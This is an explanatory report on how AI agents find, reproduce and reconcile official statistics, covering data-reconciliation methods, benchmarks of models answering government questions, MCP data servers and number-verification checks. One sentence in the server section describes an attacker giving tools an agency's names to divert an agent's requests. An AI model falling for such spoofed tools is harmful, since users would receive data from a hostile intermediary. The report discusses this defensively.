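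Correlated errors cause a different problem, which can arise when two surveys draw on the same outdated list of addresses. If the errors in the example have a correlation of 0.5, the correct weight on the weaker source drops to zero and the combined estimate is 106. At a correlation of 0.8 it is 108, which is higher than both original estimates. When two sources tend to miss in the same direction and the weaker one misses by more, a lower reading from the weaker source suggests that both are too low. An agency that overlooked a correlation of 0.5 would publish 104.8 with a variance of 0.8, when the true variance was 1.12.

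A bias that affects both sources equally does not appear in the difference between their figures. If both miss the same cash-in-hand workers, the two figures can agree and still be too low.

The size of the gap can at least be a sign that something is wrong. With variances of 4 and 1, the gap should typically be about 2.2, the square root of 5. A gap of 6 is 2.7 times that, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the errors followed a bell curve. So the figures in the example are suspicious. Either the agency has overestimated a source's accuracy or the sources measure different things, and it should find out which before publishing 104.8.

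### Benchmarking quarterly figures to annual totals

Agencies face a similar problem within a single series when quarterly figures don't add up to the more complete annual total. They can scale each year's four quarters to match the annual total, but this creates an artificial jump every January, which the IMF manual on quarterly accounts calls the "step problem".

The economist Frank Denton published the usual solution in 1971. In its proportional form, the method keeps the ratio between the final series, x, and the quarterly indicator, i, as steady as possible from one quarter to the next:

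minimise Σ (xₜ/iₜ − xₜ₋₁/iₜ₋₁)² subject to each year's quarters summing to its annual total

In this example, an indicator stays at 100 for eight quarters, and the annual totals are 400 and 444. The last column uses the now common version of the method, which allows the first quarter to change.

| Quarter | Indicator | Scaled year by year | Denton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, Q1 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 |
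| Year 1, Q2 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 |
| Year 1, Q3 | 100 | 100 | 100.5 |
| Year 1, Q4 | 100 | 100 | 103.5 |
| Year 2, Q1 | 100 | 111 | 107.5 |
| Year 2, Q2 | 100 | 111 | 110.5 |
| Year 2, Q3 | 100 | 111 | 112.5 |
| Year 2, Q4 | 100 | 111 | 113.5 |

Both methods match the annual totals. Scaling puts all the growth into one jump of 11, while the largest step in the Denton series is 4. The Denton method also changes the first year's quarters, even though the indicator already summed to the right total for that year. When an agent finds a revised figure for an old quarter, new data for a later year may therefore have caused the revision.

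The smooth rise in the last column comes from the assumption that the indicator's error changes gradually, not from observation. If a large factory had opened on the first day of year 2 and the indicator had missed it, the column with the jump would be more accurate. An agent can quote benchmarked quarterly figures as official, but it shouldn't use their exact path as evidence of when something happened.

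Mixing the two kinds of data is even riskier. The IMF warns that users who lack a separate fourth-quarter figure will wrongly derive one by subtracting three published quarters from the annual total. In the example, someone who had the original figure of 100 for each of the first three quarters of year 2 would calculate 444 − 300 = 144 for the fourth, which puts the whole year's correction into one quarter.

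Eurostat has issued common recommendations on these techniques for EU countries, as the consultancy GOPA announced in *ESS guidelines on temporal disaggregation, benchmarking and reconciliation just published by Eurostat* (2018). When a rule is published, outsiders can repeat the calculation and see how much of a figure comes from the rule.

### US output and income

Every dollar that somebody spends on a finished product becomes somebody's income. GDP, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) adds up from spending, should therefore equal gross domestic income (GDI), which it adds up from wages, profits and other earnings. BEA uses different source data for each, and the totals rarely match. It leaves both estimates as they are and enters the difference on the income side of the accounts:

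statistical discrepancy = GDP − GDI

The two measures grow at different rates only when the discrepancy between them changes as a share of GDP. The table shows recent inflation-adjusted growth, as annual rates in percent.

| Quarter and version | GDP | GDI | BEA's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025, updated estimate | 4.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Q2 2026, second estimate | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Q2 2026, as of 25 November 2026 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
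| Q3 2026, second estimate | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

In the third quarter of 2025, the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.4% on the headline measure and 2.4% on the income measure, according to BEA (2026). An annual rate is roughly four times the growth in the quarter itself, so the discrepancy between the two measures moved by about half a percent of GDP in three months. Someone who read only the headline figure would have concluded that the economy was booming, while the income data showed moderate growth.

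The gap in the second quarter of 2026 nearly closed a few weeks later. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised GDP growth from 1.5% to 2.2%, the GDI figure BEA had published with its previous estimate. GDI was the better early estimate that quarter, but one quarter is no reason to prefer it in general, and it takes longer to produce. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 put GDP growth at 3.4% and included no GDI figure, so an agent that looked up the quarter in early November would have had nothing to compare with GDP. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) then raised GDP growth to 4.3% and reported GDI growth of 4.4%.

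BEA's releases give both growth rates and their average. The average weights the two measures equally, which would be the best choice under the least-squares formula only if they were equally reliable, but readers can ignore it because the two rates are printed next to it. An agent should copy this average rather than recalculate it, because the printed rates are rounded. The rates first published for the second quarter of 2026 were 1.5 and 2.2 percent, which average 1.85. An agent would probably round that to 1.9, but BEA published 1.8, presumably because it worked from unrounded figures.

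### UK employees in a survey and in tax records

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes two measures of employee numbers. One comes from the Labour Force Survey, which interviews households, and the other from payroll records that employers send to the tax authority. In the three months to August 2026, the survey showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while the payroll records showed 92,000 fewer, according to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026).

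ONS thinks repairs to the survey caused part of the disagreement. Responses had collapsed by 2023, so ONS raised incentives for taking part and sent out more interviewers. More employed people now respond, which makes employment appear to grow faster than it has. Such repairs can improve the survey's estimate of how many people work while temporarily making its estimate of the change less accurate.

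To study the problem, ONS researchers linked individual survey responses to payroll records and changed the survey's weights to match. McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026), in *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, report that this would raise the employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points, lower it at the peak of the pandemic, and make little difference throughout 2025. The direction of the bias changed within a few years, so no fixed correction would have worked. The 2025 finding is also slightly hard to reconcile with the official explanation of the latest gap, which is that better response inflated the survey's employment growth. If the survey was about right in the summer of 2025, that explanation requires it to count too many employed people in 2026, and the linked data can't confirm this because they stop at the end of 2025.

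The Resolution Foundation, a think tank that makes its own employment estimates, had earlier found a larger bias. McKeown and Ayoubkhani attribute much of the difference to definitions. Linked records let them separate people the survey missed from people the two sources count differently, which is impossible using only the published totals.

Even so, ONS has not changed its official series. It calls the reweighting "proof of concept" work and tells users to keep using the published data. It recommends payroll records as the most reliable measure of employees, but the survey remains its lead source on labour market participation and its only source for unemployment, economic inactivity and self-employment. ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026) prints both the survey and payroll figures, warns against reading much into short-term changes in the survey, and recommends using it alongside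 the other indicators. The UK's statistics regulator accredited the payroll series in July 2025. In August 2026 ONS told the regulator that it would not seek to regain accreditation for the survey because it is concentrating on a replacement.

ONS therefore ranks the sources differently for different questions. An agent should use payroll records to answer whether the number of employees is rising, and the survey to answer how many people are unemployed. The two answers can seem to conflict even when both are correct. ActionForex's *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6%* (2026) reported on 17 November that unemployment had fallen while payrolls had shrunk by 34,000, which can happen if people become self-employed or stop looking for work.

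### Trade between two countries

Each shipment between countries should appear twice in official statistics, as one country's export and the other's import, but the two records often disagree. For 2024, Chinese customs reported about $525 billion of goods exported to the United States, while the US Census Bureau reported about $439 billion of goods imported from China.

Part of the usual disagreement comes from valuation. Exporting countries generally record what goods are worth at their own border, and many importing countries add the cost of freight and insurance. If goods worth 100 leave port and transport costs 6, the exporter records 100 and the importer 106. These are the numbers from the least-squares example, but here neither source has made an error. The right adjustment is to subtract 6 from the import figure. Precision weighting would give 104.8, which is not the value of the goods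 at either border.

Freight can't explain the gap between the Chinese and American figures, because it would make the importer's figure larger. More likely causes include goods that pass through third countries, small parcels that entered the United States without a full declaration, and false declarations. An American importer could save on tariffs by understating a value, and a Chinese exporter could gain a larger tax rebate by overstating it.

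When two countries' records of the same trade disagree, most countries publish their own figures and explain the differences in notes or joint studies. The United States and Canada instead rank import records above export records, because customs officers check imports more closely. Since 1990, each has used the other's import records as its own export figures. This removes the disagreement between their figures, but it also removes the second record that might have exposed a mistake in the import data.

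The OECD publishes a balanced set of trade figures. It first corrects for known differences such as freight and re-exports, then averages the resulting export and import figures, giving more weight to countries whose records tend to agree with those of their partners. This method estimates reliability from agreement, so it can mislead if partners share an error. Researchers who need a world table in which exports equal imports can use the balanced figures, but they won't find those numbers in either trading partner's own statistics.

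### Whether an agent may blend official figures

Statistical agencies reconcile conflicting figures using their knowledge of how they collected the data and what they learned from studying past errors, and they can publish the rule they used. An AI agent usually has only the two figures and any notes that came with them.

An agent can still use the part of the method that needs no variances. Calculating the gap, Ax₀ − b, requires only the figures and the rule that should connect them, so the agent can check whether regions add up to the national total or exports match imports. It can also compare the gap with the usual size of revisions in each series. A gap several times larger suggests a difference in definition or a mistake.

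Averaging the figures is much harder to justify. In the worked example, weighting the sources equally did worse than using the better source alone, and an agent rarely knows the ratio of the variances well enough to avoid that. Published margins of error aren't enough to establish that ratio, because they usually cover only random sampling error. They leave out errors like the one ONS found when employed people stopped answering its survey. The two figures may also measure different things, in which case no weighting is right.

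A blended figure also has no publisher, so nobody has taken responsibility for it and readers can't look it up. It goes out of date when either source figure changes, and two agents that weight the sources differently would each add a different figure to the dispute.

Averaging the UK survey's figure of +314,000 and the payroll figure of −92,000 gives a rise of 111,000 employees. But ONS has said that better response probably inflated the survey's figure, and it recommends the payroll records for measuring change. An agent that averages the two ignores this guidance, the most useful information it could have read. By coincidence, the same ONS overview gives 111,000 as the fall in payrolled employees between August 2025 and August 2026. A hurried reader checking the agent's answer might find the number and miss that it refers to a fall.

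There is still a good case for giving a single, averaged figure. People who ask for a number often need one, perhaps for a budget or a forecast. If the agent gives them two, they have to combine them or pick one, probably with less knowledge of statistics than the agent has. A simple average, such as the one BEA publishes, also has a solid mathematical defence. Someone who can't tell which of the two estimates in the example is better, and picks one at random, faces an average squared error of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Averaging the estimates halves that to 1.25. For two estimates of the same quantity, a simple average never has a larger expected squared error than a random pick, even if their errors are correlated or biased.

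This reply shows that a rule against ever combining figures would be wrong, but not that an agent should average by default. An agent seldom knows as little as someone tossing a coin, because the statistical agency has often said which source to use for which question. Following that advice is better than averaging. The mathematical result also depends on both figures estimating the same quantity, and the freight example shows that an agent can't assume they do.

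When official figures disagree, an agent should report them, say which one the agency recommends for the question, and explain the gap as far as the sources allow. If the agency publishes a blended figure, the agent can quote it as the agency's blend. If it doesn't, and the user needs one number for a calculation, the agent may work one out from figures that measure the same thing. It should then show both inputs and their weights, call the result its own estimate, and keep it out of any field meant for an official statistic. This guidance does not apply to case records, such as two birth years on file for the same pensioner.

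## Finding the official source and reproducing its figure

An agent can follow a statistical agency's advice only if it finds the agency's data and copies the figure correctly, and it can fail at either step. If a user asks what a town charges for a parking permit, the agent may never open the town's website, or it may open the right page and report the fee for another kind of permit. The user gets a wrong fee in both cases, but better searching would help only in the first.

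### Accuracy on questions about government

Liu and colleagues built their CIVI benchmark from 576 government web pages in Canada, the United States and Australia. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write multiple-choice questions from the pages, and two experts checked every question against its page and kept 4,097. The pages divide evenly among federal, state or provincial, and local government, and cover public safety, the economy, health and social protection.

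One question asks how to get a national police check in Australia. The two correct options, out of eight, are to apply through an accredited organisation and to apply through a police agency. Applying directly to the federal commission responsible for the checks is a tempting option, but it is wrong because the commission does not take applications from individuals. An agent gets the point only if it selects both correct options and no others.

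Each model could run up to three rounds of searches per question and retrieve up to ten pages.

| Model | Correct answers | Questions on which it searched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 68.5% | 47.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | At least 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.2% | 69.1% |
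| Mistral Large 3 | 55.3% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.1% | At least 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | At least 99% |

Five volunteers answered 150 of the questions with any search engine they liked and no time limit, and averaged 92.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3% on the same questions. The volunteers came from the researchers' own circle, and their score shows what a careful person can achieve with unlimited time rather than what most people would achieve in a short time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the best agents would probably do better today.

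The ten models' average accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that local pages are scarce in the models' training data. The models searched more on local questions. GPT-5.2 Chat, for example, searched on 19.1% of federal questions and 81.1% of local ones. The three GPT models lost little accuracy between federal and local questions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 22.5 percentage points.

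Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on nearly every question and came last, so searching often does not guarantee searching well. In a separate condition, Liu and colleagues ran one search with the question's exact wording and gave the model the top three results, which raised accuracy by less than one point over answering from memory. When the models could choose their own searches and search again, the average gain was 10 points. Gemini 3 Flash, however, did worse with search. By the benchmark's figures, it scored about 66.5% with search switched off and 62.4% with search available.

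### The authoritative hit rate

Liu and colleagues also measured how many of an agent's citations lead to government websites. They call this the authoritative hit rate. For one question, it is the number of official addresses the agent cited divided by all the addresses it cited. The score for a model is the average over questions:

mean hit rate = (1/|Q|) Σ (official addresses cited / all addresses cited)

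Q is the set of questions for which the model cited at least one web address. Which sites count as official depends on the level of government the question is about. Only federal sites count for a federal question, state and federal sites count for a state question, and city, California and federal sites count for a question about San Francisco. If an agent answers a San Francisco question with links to the city, the state, a newspaper and a forum, its hit rate for that question is 2/4, or 0.5.

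The models' average hit rates ranged from 0.63 to 0.71, so roughly a third of the links in a typical answer did not lead to a government site. The models ranked differently on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate but fell in the lower group on hit rate, while GPT-5.4-mini came seventh on accuracy and was in the upper group on hit rate.

An agent could score a perfect 1.0 on hit rate without ever citing the office responsible for the fact. For a question about a San Francisco parking fee, which the city sets, a federal page and an irrelevant page on the city's site would both count as hits. The measure is still useful for catching an agent that relies on forums and news sites.

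### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

To find out why an answer was wrong, Liu and colleagues gave the model the page it should have found and asked again:

1. They switched off search and supplied the page from which the question came.
2. If the model still answered wrongly, they recorded a comprehension failure.
3. If it now answered correctly, they looked at the log of the original attempt. They recorded a search bypass if the model had never searched, a retrieval failure if it had searched without retrieving the page, and a grounding failure if it had retrieved the page and still got the answer wrong.

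On average, search bypass accounted for 34.5% of wrong answers and retrieval failure for 37.6%. The researchers call these errors, 72.1% of the total, "retrieval-bound". Comprehension failures made up 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's errors, which leaves roughly a quarter for grounding failures.

The share of errors that were retrieval-bound varied widely between models. It was 92.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, which seldom searched, and 48.9% for DeepSeek V3.2, which nearly always searched. A better search engine would therefore not fix about half of DeepSeek's errors, because the model either already had the right page in its results or would have misread it anyway.

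The 72.1% is probably an upper limit on what better searching could fix. In the repeat test, the model saw a single page, typically about 1,000 words, and nothing that contradicted it. A real search might return that page among nine others, some out of date or from a different city, and the model could still choose wrongly. The method also counts a case as a retrieval failure when the agent found a different official page with the same information and misread it.

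One comprehension failure would be hard for a user to catch. Australia's page on its Child Care Subsidy says that a child at secondary school may qualify if they need supervision and are 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 had this page and repeated both conditions correctly, but selected the option "13–18 years and needs supervision" and left out "13 years of age or under". A parent checking the conditions in the answer against the page would have found no difference.

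### The IMF's test with a named source

The CIVI questions are mostly about rules and services. For statistics, the IMF ran a test that removed the problem of choosing a source by naming it in the question. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, asked ChatGPT for a table of growth rates in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The economics blog Conversable Economist gives the design and results:

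| Setting | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 10 | 34% |
| A new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| Same conversation, with the report loaded | 5 | 14% |

Each table has 56 growth rates, covering seven countries over eight years. The percentages are presumably shares of individual growth rates, not of whole tables, since 34% of ten tables would be 3.4 tables.

The 17% is the best guide for someone who asks once. ChatGPT can copy its earlier tables within a conversation, so ten answers from one conversation may contain little more information than one or two. For the same reason, five prompts in one conversation are too few to show that loading the report made the answers worse, though they do show that having the right document was not enough to ensure correct answers.

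Some of the wrong growth rates may have been real figures from an earlier issue of the report. A single percentage can't distinguish those from invented ones. Giving the agent a newer issue would fix only the outdated figures, but an agent that invents numbers needs a different way of producing them.

The form in which an agent receives data seems to matter a lot. For the US Digital Corps, a government fellowship for young technologists, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues tested models on two American databases in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*. When they pasted a database's reply, a short record with labelled values, into the prompt, ChatGPT picked out the right value every time. A whole report contains many more nearby numbers that a model could confuse with the right one. Structure also helps with ordinary text, though less. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of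 official statistics* (2026) cites a study in which retrieval accuracy was 90.7% on well-structured policy text and 85.6% on a less structured collection.

### Letting the database supply the number

StatGPT, the IMF's query-writing tool, takes its numbers from a database. Suppose a user asks how fast Germany's economy grew in 2023. The work would go as follows:

1. The model chooses a dataset, such as the database behind the *World Economic Outlook*.
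2. It translates the question into the database's codes for country, measure, frequency and year.
3. An ordinary program sends this query to the agency's API (application programming interface), a channel through which programs request data.
4. The database returns the stored value, and the user sees it unchanged.

Tebrake and colleagues say this delivers the exact published figure "every time". If the model picks the wrong measure, however, the query returns the exact figure for that wrong measure.

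For people without such a tool, the paper suggests using a series of prompts, as Conversable Economist explains. The user starts with a broad question, narrows it to one dataset and then asks for the figure. This takes longer, but the user can see which dataset the assistant has chosen and object before it gives a figure.

An MCP server gives a general-purpose assistant a similar route. Mendoza and colleagues built one for PLACES, a set of local health estimates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and another for USAspending, the government's database of contracts, grants and loans. Their example is the share of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, who went to the dentist in 2018:

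1. The model looks through the server's tools and finds one that fetches PLACES data.
2. It reads which details the tool requires: a year, a code for the health measure and a type of area.
3. It fills in 2018, "DENTIST" and county, and sends them to the server.
4. The server turns them into a database query and passes back the reply.
5. The model reads the reply and writes the answer.

In the last step, the model writes the number itself, so a copying error is still possible.

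Without a server, an assistant may reach the official website but find no data there. PLACES and USAspending both load their data with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser, and Mendoza and colleagues believe that most AI search tools don't run it. ChatGPT often relied instead on news articles or other reports with older numbers. It sometimes cited PLACES for figures that PLACES did not contain, with a link to a real CDC page. In one test, a slower kind of agent, which operates a browser as a person would, loaded the USAspending site but set the wrong filters and returned a wrong answer after more than 16 minutes. With the server, the right answer took about a minute.

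### What the American pilot measured

Summaries of this pilot differ on its main result. *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* (Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, 2026), the announcement of the study, reports that accuracy improved "by 95%". In the report itself, accuracy rose from 18% to 95%. A 95% improvement on 18% would reach only about 35%, so the announcement greatly understates the result.

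FedScoop correctly wrote "to 95%" but compared it with starting points of 0% for USAspending and 2.1% for PLACES. Those starting points were ChatGPT and Gemini scores, while the 95% was from Claude Sonnet 4, which answered a partly different set of questions. The fair comparison is Claude with and without the servers. Without them, Claude gave no answer to any PLACES question and answered 15 of 22 USAspending questions incorrectly.

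The 95% also rests on only 29 questions. With the servers, Claude correctly answered all 10 PLACES questions and 17 of the 19 USAspending questions (89.5%). Averaging the two rates gives about 95%, but counting every question equally gives 93%. One of the two misses happened because part of the USAspending database was down. Seven of the 19 USAspending questions asked about definitions and methods, and ChatGPT and Gemini had already answered those perfectly without a server.

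The pilot server made some answers worse on three more USAspending questions, which needed data it could not reach. Claude had previously tended to admit that it could not find the data, but with the server connected it sometimes used an unsuitable tool and confidently gave a wrong answer. Across both databases, Claude declined to answer in only 3.4% of trials. In the earlier tests without servers, ChatGPT had declined 22% of data questions and Gemini 80%, although some of that difference may come from the change of model.

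The PLACES results show why the people who know a dataset should help build its server. CDC publishes most PLACES estimates two years after collecting the survey data, so the figures for 2022 are in the 2024 release. When asked for 2022 figures, ChatGPT and Gemini typically looked in the 2022 release, and ChatGPT answered incorrectly in 73% of trials on PLACES figures. The documentation that mentions the delay is on another company's website and describes it only for the 2023 release. Someone at CDC could write the rule into the server once, so that users no longer need to discover it.

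Some models rarely use such guidance when they can search instead. Cho, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM within MCP Matters*, tested 24 models on a server for Korean law. The server's instructions include a table of identification numbers for 20 frequently requested laws, so a model asked for the Civil Act can fetch it directly. When the researchers removed the server's search tool, 23 of the 24 models used the table at least 98% of the time. With the search tool present, nine models used the table less than 15% of the time and usually searched for a number they already had.

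Newer models were not reliably better at using the table. GPT-4.1 used it in 99% of trials and GPT-5 in 1%. An emphatic instruction to use the table helped some models, but GPT-5.2's rate fell from 5% to 0%. Adding a worked example raised it to 100%. Cho and colleagues scored only the model's first step, and a model that searches unnecessarily may still reach the right law. But a model that skips a table in the server's instructions could presumably also skip a warning about release years there. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in the American pilot, used the table in every trial under every condition, so the pilot's 95% may not carry over to other assistants.

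### Who runs the server

Governments are building more of these connections. GovInsider's *Using MCPs to close the trust gap between LLMs and open data* describes pilots on parliamentary budget amendments in Brazil and energy statistics in Uruguay. In the United States, the General Services Administration organised a hackathon from September to November 2026 for officials at all levels of government to build prototypes. According to FedScoop, the Census Bureau's server does not yet cover all the Bureau's data, and its chief innovation officer told an online panel that the protocol is "one of many answers".

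Private developers have built servers for the same data. Mendoza and colleagues found several for the Census Bureau and one for USAspending, all made without the agencies' involvement. An agent that connects to one of these is again getting official data through an intermediary, whose developer may have left out a footnote or misunderstood a code. An attacker could also give a server's tools the same names as an agency's tools to divert an agent's requests. Mendoza and colleagues propose an official registry that lists only servers federal agencies have developed and checked. An agent could then start with the responsible agency and look up its server, instead of choosing the server with the most promising description.

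So far, these servers help little with the local questions on which the CIVI models scored worst. Most give access to national datasets, while a resident who wants to know when the city will clear the snow needs a page on the city's website. Until cities publish such information in a form that programs can query, agents will have to search websites for it.

### Checking a number before the user sees it

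A link shows where a number supposedly came from, but the model may have copied the number wrongly. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* adds that average accuracy scores are little help, because a reader needs to know whether this particular number matches the official data.

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a check on each number just before it appears on the screen. He works at the World Bank, and his demonstration asks for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024:

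1. The model requests the figure from a server, which returns a record. The record contains the indicator, the country, the year, the value 5.69201612823412 and an identifier, 0328.
2. The model writes its answer as "5.69%" and attaches the identifier to the number.
3. A separate program looks up record 0328 and compares 5.69 with the value stored there, following a declared policy.
4. The program marks the number as verified if it satisfies the policy and adds a warning if it doesn't. A number without an identifier gets no mark.

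The demonstration uses the strictest policy, exact equality, so 5.69 gets a warning although it is a perfectly sensible rounding. Other policies allow rounding, a change of unit such as "thousand" for 1,000, or a margin of error for numbers that come with a word like "about". For rounding to d decimal places, the rule is:

round_d(displayed number) = round_d(source value)

For approximate figures, the displayed number must lie within a fixed margin δ or a proportional margin ρ of the source value, whichever is larger:

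|displayed number − source value| ≤ max(δ, ρ × |source value|)

With a 5% margin and no fixed margin, any number from about 5.41 to 5.98 passes. The table applies four policies to the Philippine figure.

| Text in the answer | Exact | Two decimals | Whole number | Within 5%, with "about" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69 | Warning | Verified | Verified | Warning |
| 5.7 | Warning | Warning | Verified | Warning |
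| about 5.9 | Warning | Warning | Verified | Verified |
| about 6 | Warning | Warning | Verified | Warning |
| 6.4 | Warning | Warning | Verified | Warning |

The whole-number policy verifies every row, including the incorrect 6.4. It rounds both the displayed number and the source value, and 6.4 and 5.692 both round to 6. A safer rule would round only the source value and require the displayed number to equal the result, so it would accept 6 but reject 6.4.

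Even with that repair, whether a figure is verified depends heavily on the choice of policy. Solatorio opens his paper with an example of the errors he wants to prevent, in which a model gives Philippine growth as 6% instead of 5.7%. Later he shows that a policy allowing rounding to whole numbers would verify the 6%. Both treatments are defensible, since 6% is accurate enough for a conversation but too rough for an economic forecast. He suggests that the agencies publishing the data also publish the policy, which would spare developers from inventing their own.

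The program that displays the answer adds the mark, so a model can't get a number verified by typing a tick beside it. But the model has to attach the identifiers, and any number it leaves without one appears unmarked. Solatorio reports that models did this reasonably well in early experiments, but he gives no figures and says the method needs more testing. The method also doesn't yet cover numbers that the model calculates, such as the difference between two growth rates.

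The program checks only the number, not the sentence around it. If the model attached identifier 0328 to a sentence about Indonesia, the program would still mark the Philippine growth rate as verified. In a milder case from the demonstration, the model wrote that Philippine growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69%, although nothing in the record it had retrieved marked the value as a forecast. If the policy had allowed two decimals, that sentence would have appeared with a tick.

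### Exact copies of the wrong figure

A structured query works well with a check on the displayed number, because the query retrieves the stored value and the check catches copying errors. Neither step detects a request for the wrong data.

PLACES, for example, has two values for the share of adults in West Lafayette, Indiana, who lacked social support in 2022. The plain figure is 26.5%. The age-adjusted figure, which estimates what the share would be if the town had a standard mix of ages, is 22.3%. A charity that wants to know how many residents need help should use 26.5%, and a researcher comparing the town with an older one should use 22.3%. The program would verify either number, even if it were the wrong one for the user's purpose.

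A figure from an outdated record can also pass the comparison. Suppose an agent saved the Bureau of Labor Statistics' record of US payroll jobs for March 2025 before the Bureau revised it in February 2026. If the agent used that record to answer a question in April 2026, its answer of 159,275,000 would match the record exactly, although the official level was by then 158,377,000. A record in Solatorio's format can include the dataset's version, but the comparison doesn't use it, so the agent would have to fetch the record again or check separately for a newer one.

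An exact match also doesn't help if the source is wrong. If a server drew on the Bureau's stray test page, which gives a revision of −818,000 for the wrong year, it would supply that number with a valid identifier and the program would verify it. Solatorio accepts this limit and says his method guarantees that a figure matches the chosen source, not that it is true.

The people who test agents can make the same kinds of mistake. One question in the American pilot asks which Florida county has the most adults with depression. The answer key gives Bradford County, with 5,110, and Putnam County, with 14,934 after age adjustment. These seem to be the counties with the highest rates, not the highest numbers. Elsewhere the key lists 193,043 adults with asthma in Miami-Dade County, or 9% of the total, which implies about 2.1 million adults. Miami-Dade would have more adults with depression than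 Putnam unless its rate was below 1%. An agent that confused rates with numbers would therefore have scored better on this question than one that correctly named a large county.

Solatorio warns that users may take the tick as a guarantee that the whole answer is correct. A label such as "matches the source record" would be more accurate than "verified". The program could also print the series name, period and version next to the number, taking them from the record instead of from the model's sentence. A reader in West Lafayette would then at least see the words "age-adjusted" and could ask whether that was the figure they wanted.

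## Identifying why sources disagree and what answer that calls for

The two figures for social support in West Lafayette differ only because one is age-adjusted, so an agent can give whichever suits the user's purpose. If one were out of date or wrong, the agent would have to answer differently.

### Five types of conflict

Earlier research mostly dealt with one kind of disagreement at a time. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) proposed five kinds and a suitable answer for each.

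| Type | How the sources relate | Example | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | They agree, perhaps in more or less detail | The Titanic sailed on "10 April 1912" or in "April 1912" | State the fact without hedging |
| Complementary information | The answers differ, but one person could accept them all | Whether public transport is faster than driving, which depends on the city | Combine the answers without presenting a debate |
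| Conflicting opinions or findings | The answers are incompatible and people dispute the matter | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Summarise the views neutrally |
| Outdated information | The answers differ because the facts changed | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage | Give the latest answer and, optionally, mention older ones |
| Misinformation | At least one source is probably wrong | A page gives the date of a television season's last episode as its release date | Ignore the wrong source |

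Other research, such as *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), studies conflicts between retrieved text and what the model learned in training. Detecting such a conflict doesn't explain why two retrieved sources disagree.

### How well models name the type and answer

To test models on the five types, Cattan and colleagues built CONFLICTS, a set of 458 questions with about nine Google results each. They took the questions from existing collections that tend to produce disagreement. They gave the models a passage of a few hundred words from each page because Google's short snippets often left out essential context. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave years including 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles showed that these were the dates of different events in the company's history.

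Two annotators with linguistic expertise independently labelled each question, then discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They found no conflict in 161 questions, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in only 5. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines keep most false pages out of the top results. Five cases are too few to measure how models treat false sources. The proportions depend on which questions were chosen, so they don't measure how often web pages disagree.

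Five models named the correct type for 53.1% to 65.3% of the questions. A model that always chose "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

Cattan and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers suited the type of conflict. With an ordinary prompt, 59.4% to 68.3% did. When a model named the type first and used that label to write its answer, the share rose by 9 points on average. When the researchers supplied the correct type, it rose by 24 points. A language model judged the answers, and it agreed with human judges on 89 of 100 examples.

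Unsuitable answers often contained the right fact. One model gave the correct premiere date for the television season, then added that the season "was released" on the wrong date, as if both were true.

The table shows the share of suitable answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, which did best with the ordinary prompt.

| Type | Ordinary prompt | Model names the type first | Researchers supply the type |
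|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| All questions | 68.3% | 76.6% | 89.3% |

Naming the type of conflict first helped with disputed questions but almost nowhere else. For outdated or false sources, the gain was about one question. This limits its value for official records, which usually concern facts with one right answer. Even with the correct label, the model handled about a fifth of the outdated or false cases badly, so better labels alone would not be enough.

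### Whether the classification needs a language model

*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper way to identify the type of conflict. A typed decision model takes the question and sources and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without writing text. The study ran 11 such models from seven providers on 406 of the CONFLICTS questions, with the original instructions.

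| System | Correct type | Cost per 1,000 questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0% | $3.65 | 2.18 |
| Liquid d1 Ultra, the best decision model | 67.0% | $0.18 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.3% | $1.66 | 1.55 |
| ScaleDown Classify-1, the weakest decision model | 50.0% | $0.24 | 0.72 |

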